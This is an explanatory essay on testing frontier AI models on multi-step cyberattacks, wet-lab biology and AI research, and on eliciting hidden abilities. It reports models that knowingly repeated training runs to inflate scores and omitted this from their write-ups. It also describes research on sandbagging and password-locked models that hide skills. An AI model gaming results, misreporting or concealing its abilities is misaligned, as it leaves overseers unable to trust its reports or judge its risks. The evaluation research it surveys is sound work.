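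Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so evaluators have to compare them by time and cost instead of success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. (The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.) Evaluators can keep measuring progress this way for a while after a range has become too easy.

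### Did Mythos Preview stand out more on the range?

AISI described Mythos Preview's results in April as "continued improvement" on single challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. This wording suggests that the model improved mainly at connecting steps, but the scores are only weak evidence for that.

gentic news, in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, lists AISI's scores for several models on expert challenges. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. (AISI's own figure for Mythos Preview in April was 73%, so the later comparison may have used different tasks or runs.) Mythos Preview was therefore 16 to 20 percentage points ahead of these two models on single challenges. On the range, it completed 69% of the steps and Opus 4.6 completed 50%, a lead of 19 points. The two percentages measure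 different things and the runners-up differ, but the leads are about the same size.

Mythos Preview looks exceptional only in the number of runs it finished, which was three to Opus 4.6's zero. If the two models were equally likely to finish a run, Mythos Preview would still get all three finishes about one time in ten. Counting only finished runs also exaggerates steady progress, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring does on other long tasks.

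GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on both kinds of test. It scored 71.4% on the expert challenges and finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same number as Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who made a similar comparison across several cyber benchmarks. Any advantage Mythos Preview had in connecting steps was small or short-lived.

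### Where the unfinished runs stopped

The April results also give some information about where in the attack Mythos Preview failed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, then by the pⁿ formula a 30% chance of finishing would imply a success rate per step of

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

The average number of steps completed would be

p + p² + … + p³² ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run. Its three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged nearly 18. If every step were equally likely to stop a run, unfinished runs would average about 12. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs tended to get past the middle of the attack, which suggests that its failures clustered in the later steps.

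With only seven unfinished runs, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. Opus 4.6's results also hint that the steps aren't equally hard. It averaged 16 steps, so if every step were equally hard, it would have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none.

The later steps may be harder, or the model may have run out of budget before completing them. Publishing where each run stopped and how many tokens it had left would show which explanation is right. The model can keep retrying a failed step in a range, so a single error doesn't end the run. The 96.3% is therefore closer to the chance of eventually completing a step than to the chance of getting it right the first time.

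*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the 32 steps as nine milestones. The milestones show roughly where a run stopped, but not whether it stopped because a step was too hard or because the budget ran out.

### How token budgets change the result

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt, and so how many ideas it can try. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a run on a range and up to 50 million for the harder challenges. Runs this long exceed what a model can read at once, so the scaffold shortens earlier text during the run.

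Scores on The Last Ones were still rising when the models reached 100 million tokens. AISI expects that more tokens would have raised them further, so the figure of 3 finishes in 10 partly reflects its token limit. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI uses a much smaller limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. It estimates how long a single cyber task would take an expert if a model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas its earlier estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

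AISI says its cap "understates what frontier models can do". The set contains six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. An evaluator who saw only the capped result on the sixth task might have concluded that GPT-5.5 lacked a skill when it only needed to work for longer.

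AISI keeps the token cap so that it can compare older and newer models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so capped tests may underestimate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

The difference in token budgets also complicates comparisons between single tasks and ranges. A model with 100 million tokens might complete a step within a range that it couldn't complete as a separate challenge with 2.5 million. To find out whether the model has trouble combining steps, an evaluator would have to test each step of the range separately, with as many tokens as the model typically spends on it in a full run.

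AISI's posts report no such test. Mythos Preview completed the six longest single tasks every time, even with the cap, but its later checkpoint failed to finish The Last Ones in 4 of 10 runs. This may be a composition failure, or the range may contain something that Mythos Preview can't do reliably even in isolation, since the six tasks aren't steps of the range.

### Do single-task tests understate the risk?

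Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, distinguishes three levels of testing in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*:

- A task-level test covers one skill, such as writing a piece of code.
- A path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, which is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal and what each step depends on.
- A campaign-level test simulates a full attack with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information.

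Capture-the-flag challenges belong to the first level. The Last Ones has a planted route, so it is closest to a path-level test, while Zero Energy is closer to a campaign.

According to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks hide these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". Read literally, this conclusion is backwards, because a model that can't connect the steps is less dangerous than its scores on single tasks suggest.

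The claim makes more sense if it is about differences between models. Small gains on single steps can add up to a large gain on a whole attack, so an evaluator who looked only at task scores would underestimate how much more dangerous a new model was than the last one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an example, because Irregular gave the same two models both kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
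|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-step scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra leads by at most 15 points on the single tasks but by 32 on the scenarios. Small gains on each step could explain the larger lead, even without better coordination. If a scenario had ten equally difficult steps, success rates of about 88% and 95% per step would produce overall scores of about 27% and 59%. Better coordination might also have contributed, but these scores aren't enough to tell whether it did. Either way, someone who saw only the single-task scores would have missed most of the change.

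Irregular's claim can also apply to the help a model gives a beginner. An expert who can already plan an attack and fix what goes wrong mainly needs help with individual tasks, and may be able to make up for a model's poor coordination. A beginner also depends on the model for planning and troubleshooting, which tests of single tasks don't measure. Irregular designed its scenarios partly to find out whether a model could guide a beginner through a complete attack. A model that can do this well would be more dangerous in a beginner's hands than its scores on single tasks indicate.

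An evaluator can also underestimate the risk by multiplying single-task success rates. Mythos Preview's success rate on expert challenges was 73%. If it had the same independent chance of passing each of the range's 32 steps, it would finish about one run in 24,000. It actually finished three in ten. Most steps of the range are probably easier than an expert challenge, and the model could retry the ones it failed. A low score on hard single tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can't complete a long attack made up mostly of easier ones.

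### Scoring the difficulty of coordination

Irregular has also tried to put a number on how much harder a whole operation is than its steps. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, experts divide a scenario into steps before testing any model on it, then score how difficult each step would be for a person. They give a separate score from 0 to 10 for planning and coordination, which Irregular calls orchestration. With n steps scored s₁ to sₙ and an orchestration score of O, the difficulty of the scenario is

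O ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The logarithm makes the hardest steps count most. Two steps scored 3.0 each combine to 3.7, and ten combine to about 5.3. Irregular divides the orchestration score by five, so it can add at most two points.

Irregular applied the method to a simulated ten-step espionage operation. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole operation scored 5.4, a medium difficulty. Orchestration, or coordinating the steps, scored 4.2, so it contributed about 0.8 of the extra two points, less than the 1.2 that came from having nine more steps to complete.

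The limit of two points is Irregular's current best estimate for people. Models may find coordination harder than people do, as they did in the tests by Alazraki and colleagues. The step-by-step scores are more useful than the total for finding such a problem. If a model keeps stopping at a step that is easy by itself, the evaluator can look for information that the model failed to carry over from earlier steps.

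### A danger threshold that describes a whole attack

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model can reach this threshold in two ways.

A model can reach OpenAI's threshold in either of two ways, so OpenAI would have to rule out both to show that a model falls short. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, which requires a narrow set of skills at a very high level. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. This involves a whole operation, so even high capture-the-flag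 scores can't establish that a model can do it.

OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, whereas the LessWrong post on warning levels describes the opposite burden of proof in biology. The difference may be partly because a developer can run a simulated cyberattack from start to finish.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results evidence for that rating. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy had a carefully reviewed design, but nobody was defending it, and the models started with access they shouldn't have had.

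Human defenders would test a model's ability to avoid detection, the skill that improved least in Irregular's comparison. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52% of the evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It still scored 59% on Irregular's whole-attack scenarios, which evidently don't all require evasion that difficult. But on a network with a good security team, one alarm could end an attack that would have succeeded in Zero Energy. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now probably need active defenders. They acknowledge that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

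## Biology and AI research: good steps and failed projects

Evaluators can run most of a cyberattack as one continuous task on a simulated network, and the newest models complete it. Whole projects are harder to test in biology, where experiments need a real laboratory, and in AI research, where a project may have no right answer that a program can check. In both fields, models score well on many of the separate steps but have done much worse in the few studies of larger projects.

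### Written and single-task tests in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of expert-written questions about laboratory work with viruses. By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on biology benchmarks of this kind, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

ABC-Bench, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests what an agent can do rather than what it knows. Its three tasks are to plan how to divide a long piece of DNA into fragments that a company can manufacture, to get an order past the checks such companies run for dangerous sequences, and to write code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median biologist with a PhD on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 planned the fragments perfectly in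 every run. Models did worse at getting past the checks, a task for which nobody has published a method. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because every task involved programming, which was the biologists' weakest skill.

SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini. A human assistant gave the model instructions and photographs and passed back any error messages. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. This result is encouraging for the benchmark, but with only three runs, the true success rate could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence).

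AI models can also raise a beginner's scores on tests like these. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds, and their share of correct answers was only about 3.5 times as high. On the fragment task from ABC-Bench, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 with AI. The one exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58.

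### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI also helps novices in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and materials, and they could try as often as they liked.

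The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three, which the researchers call the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

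| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

These results don't rule out a large effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Only nine people did, so the results are compatible with any effect from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

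AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were included. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

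Most people who grew cells successfully did not complete the other two core tasks. In the AI group, about 53 people grew cells and only 4 of them (8%) completed the other two tasks, compared with 5 of about 42 (12%) in the internet group. AI may have helped more people complete the first core task without increasing the number who completed all three.

The participants failed individual tasks, so these low completion rates aren't composition failures. The trial hardly tested whether they could combine the tasks. When they produced the virus, for example, they used DNA supplied by the researchers instead of DNA they had assembled themselves. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in a real project. The trial is better evidence that people can fail at physical tasks even with help from models that do well on written tests about such work.

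### What the person at the bench adds

A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a person has to handle the cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show what the work should look like.

Lack of hands-on skill doesn't explain all the failures, though. Growing cells depends heavily on it, but more than half of the novices without AI succeeded, which surprised the researchers. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right fragments and reagents, and far fewer people managed it than expected. The models often suggested the wrong ones, so although the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to request the right ones.

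Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 give better advice. At least some of the failures in the trial were therefore due to the models' knowledge rather than the participants' practical skills.

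The person also has to troubleshoot. A benchmark question written by an expert already contains the right technical terms and relevant details, but a novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what went wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Participants who wrote and read more text with the models were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

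Persistence matters because the work takes days and attempts often fail. The researchers paid participants by the hour and promised a bonus for completing the study, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A determined attacker might keep going longer than eight weeks, but would probably not start with a free, fully equipped laboratory.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, because GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. There seems to be no later randomised trial in a wet lab, so nobody knows whether the better advice of 2026 models would help more novices finish. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that trained scientists also get less from AI in lab work than in desk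 work.

### Choosing the next experiment

Besides physical work, a laboratory project requires someone to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this kind of judgment with 20 decisions from real work in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records the scientists had at the time and has to commit to a next step. It is then scored on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided.

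GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so they had apparently failed to identify which part of it was relevant.

A hint can also give away part of the answer, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. The agents attempted each task only once, and the scoring treats the laboratory's decision as correct, although another experiment might have been just as good. Reilly and colleagues work at Gamow Labs, the company that built the benchmark, and no one else seems to have reported results yet.

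### AI research: papers that failed after the engineering worked

In AI research, models do best on programming tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, considers this effectively the highest score possible, because errors in a benchmark can make a perfect score impossible.

Other benchmarks come closer to research. RE-Bench gives agents seven machine learning engineering problems and scores the results automatically. PostTrainBench asks an agent to train small language models further to answer questions better. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while human teams reached 51.1%. The agent therefore achieved about 36% of the human teams' improvement. The human teams trained the models at their own laboratories,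 so they probably had much more time and computing power.

These benchmarks all give the agent a score to improve, but many research questions don't come with one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented computers, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

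The engineering went better than most of the study's coauthors had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the scaffold. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

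Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but gave up on the best ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

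Feedback didn't lead the agents to fix their projects. Each could ask a separate copy of the model to review its paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

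Two projects are too few to give a failure rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports a better result from a different test, in which a paper written entirely by an AI system passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the paper was one of three entered. At that acceptance rate, about two out of three ordinary submissions would have got in on average.

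### A known method that agents couldn't match

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a more clearly defined goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the agents' improvement with that of a method from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used for training.

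GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and the figure drops to 15% after adjusting for this and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model could do.

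Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make the method look better. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the true score. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

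Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their agents may have behaved differently because they had no numerical target to beat. In either case, someone who relied on the agents' own conclusions would have been misled by an inflated result or by a negative result that the experiments were too weak to support.

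The latest models still have trouble with complete pieces of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### A failure to combine or an untested component?

Perhaps none of these are composition failures. If a project needs good judgment about what to try next, and no benchmark measured that judgment, the model may just lack a component that nobody tested. Research has many components that benchmarks could miss. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that contribute to AI research and acknowledges that it may have overlooked some. In biology, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 for interpreting raw laboratory data. Everyday experiments produce ambiguous images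 and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the figures in published papers may leave out.

This objection is often right, but taken too far it would rule out composition failures by definition, because someone could always call "putting the parts together" another component that the model lacks. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the supposedly missing component on its own. If the model fails that test, the earlier tests left out a component the project needs. If it passes but still goes wrong at that point in the project, it has failed to combine what it can do.

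LabBench tests one such component, choosing the next experiment, and the agents mostly fail. An evaluator who tested only their knowledge and their reading of past results would have missed this component. But the choice itself has parts, and the hints suggest that the agents had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it. The same mistake can therefore be both a missing component of the project and a composition failure within a single decision.

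The rejected papers are harder to classify. The reviewing copy of the model identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. Since the agents could also revise a paper, their failure to fix these faults looks like a composition failure. However, the reviewer listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They may have lacked the ability to tell which criticism mattered most. The reviewer also never saw a good paper, so it might have rejected good papers too. Testing it on a mix of strong and weak papers would show whether it could judge quality.

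The study's coauthors don't agree on the cause either. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed approaches. The agents regularly used such copies for other tasks but rarely for starting over, which is closer to a failure to combine skills than to a missing skill.

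Evaluators can also supply the missing component and see whether the rest of the project succeeds. Owen and Bye did this when they gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. They also tested newer models that had probably learned about the method in training. All of these models still fell short of the published result, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only problem. Fable 5.1 started to implement the right method but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. The method had worked in the original paper, so these results were more likely due to a mistake in the implementation than to a bad idea.

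The agents that wrote the rejected papers also gave up on ideas after weak experiments. In both studies, the agents seem to have had trouble telling a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea. SWE-Bench doesn't measure this skill, because a programmer fixing a reported fault already knows that the program should work. The skill may therefore be an untested component. Evaluators could test it by showing a model failed experiments, some with a flawed idea and others with a flawed test, and asking which are which.

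Whether someone using the model could supply the missing part matters more for safety than what that part is called. An experienced researcher can choose the experiments and leave the engineering to agents, so two rejected papers are weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research that people direct. Similarly, a trained biologist might notice the bad advice that misled novices in the wet-lab trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a level that calls for extra safeguards, but finds that none reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

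## Estimating ability that a test did not show

When a model passes a test of each part of a task but fails the whole task, the evaluator can conclude only that it failed with those prompts and tools, within that budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited that ability.

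This pattern is a warning for developers deciding whether to release a model. A model that fails the parts of a task lacks knowledge or skills that may take months of expensive training to add, but one that passes the parts and fails the whole may lack only something small, such as a script that copies the result of one step into the next. Someone else can write that script after the release, when the developer has less control over the model, or none if the weights are public.

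### How much tools and prompts have added

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

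Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have been needed to reach the improved score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20.

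Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for training GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Other techniques make each answer more expensive instead. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark but multiplied the cost of an answer by about 200. That would be too expensive for a public chatbot, but not for someone who needs only one good answer.

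These estimates come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. Researchers seldom publish techniques that fail, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. The gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. Developers now build written reasoning and web browsing into their models, so a test of a 2026 model already includes much of what these techniques added in 2023. The review shows that large, cheap improvements have happened, but it doesn't show how much more improvement is possible.

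*Frontier Lag* also cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. On such tasks, an older model in a good scaffold could beat a newer one in a poor scaffold.

### Bringing back an ability that a model hides

It is hard to tell whether elicitation has found everything a model can do, because nobody knows the model's full ability in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding known abilities in models. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to restore the full performance without the password.

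For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from one letter than from a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

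The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and contained many errors, the locked models recovered only part of their ability, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, restored most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics. The locked models were imitating a weak model that hardly ever solved a mathematics problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

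*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) revisits *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of elicitation methods. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal representations as it runs, failed, and they recommended fine-tuning.

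Le and colleagues got steering to work by setting the signal to the value it has when the same model is answering honestly, rather than adding a fixed amount. On multiple-choice questions, this closed 94 to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It closed only 44% of the gap on one of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and it failed on models whose training disrupts the relevant signals each time they run.

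In one model, Le and colleagues moved the signal gradually from its locked value to its honest one. Accuracy stayed low until the signal had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. An evaluator who stopped at 40% would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator knows that the method works on similar models.

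### When there may be nothing to unlock

All these models hid a skill they already had. In a composition failure, the model may never have formed the combined skill. Steering of the kind Le and colleagues used would then have no signal to copy, because it takes that signal from a state in which the model does the task properly.

One experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues comes closer to composition. Small models learned to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, but without the password they treated half of the functions as if they did nothing. Fine-tuning restored the missing functions. Models that had hidden them from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned to hide them later. But these models hid only individual functions. They could chain functions together all along, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model can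 gain that ability.

The training experiments are a better guide to ability that a test did not show, and their results vary much more. Cheng's model improved after 50 mixed questions, while Krishnamurthy's gained nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen worked two-part solutions. The number of examples a model needs is therefore a clue to what was wrong. A model that needs only one or two probably had the ability already, because so few examples can hardly teach a new skill, but if it needs thousands, the training probably created the ability.

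Between those extremes, an evaluator often can't tell whether 50 fine-tuning examples revealed an ability or taught it. The difference may not matter for a release decision, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can use the ability either way. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and they acknowledge that this leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily add.

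### An order for the tests

An evaluator who finds a composition failure can add help in stages, starting with the cheapest. Suppose a school asks an AI agent to plan a vegetable garden. The agent has to read a laboratory's soil report, choose crops that suit the soil, work out planting dates from frost records, and order seeds within a budget. The evaluator runs every test 20 times. (The task and all the numbers are invented.)

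1. Check the parts. The agent gets each of the four parts right 19 times out of 20. If its errors are independent, it should produce about 16 good plans in 20 attempts at the whole task. A much lower score on one part would point to a missing component instead.
2. Try the whole task. The agent produces two good plans, far fewer than unreliable parts would explain. The transcripts show that it correctly reads the soil's pH as 5.2, which is quite acidic, and then orders spinach, which grows badly in acidic soil. When the evaluator gave it a pH of 5.2 and asked only for crops, it chose potatoes.
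3. Supply the link between two parts. The evaluator copies "pH 5.2" into the instructions for choosing crops and changes nothing else. If the agent now produces ten good plans, it was mostly failing to carry that result forward, and a scaffold that stores results could do this for it. If it still produces two, the evaluator should try another link, such as the one between frost dates and the seed order.
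4. Allow a larger budget. The agent gets ten times as many tokens and a chance to revise its plan. If it improves, it could find its mistakes but had been running out of room to fix them. If it stops early with most of the tokens unused, it probably doesn't notice the mistakes, and a still larger budget is unlikely to help.
5. Fine-tune on a few combined examples. The agent trains on 20 complete plans for other schools, with different soils and climates. If it then produces about 16 good plans, and its scores on the parts haven't changed, a small amount of training was enough to remove the composition failure. If nothing changes, the evidence that it can't do the task is much stronger than it was after the second test.
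6. Retest later checkpoints. If the next version produces 12 good plans with no help at all, the developer's ordinary training has begun to supply what was missing, and the earlier failure says little about future versions.

The evaluator should keep each kind of help in place while adding the next, because a real user could combine them. The stage at which the agent first succeeds also shows who could get it to do the task. Anyone who reads a transcript can copy a number from it into a prompt, and anyone with money can buy more tokens, but fine-tuning requires open weights or a developer that offers training as a service.

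A negative result from fine-tuning needs a control. The evaluator could take a copy of a model that makes good garden plans, train it to make them only when the prompt contains a password, and check that fine-tuning on the same 20 examples restores the skill without the password. If it doesn't, the training method is too weak for the agent's failure to be much evidence that it lacks the skill.

Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task is itself hazardous, because it could produce a model that can do the task and a set of examples that teaches others how. Evaluators can use harmless tasks with a similar structure instead, but they have to choose them carefully. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others. This suggests that the harmless task should be one the model also fails, since training it on something it already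 does well may not fix the relevant failure.

### What rules require on elicitation and safety margins

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some of the most detailed public rules on this. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, which the Commission classifies as having "systemic risk". Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

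According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's appendix on elicitation requires methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include more computing power per answer, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, which cover most of the help in the garden example.

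The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements in ability after the assessment, and safeguards that people might get around. The code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Developers must also report how they elicited the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

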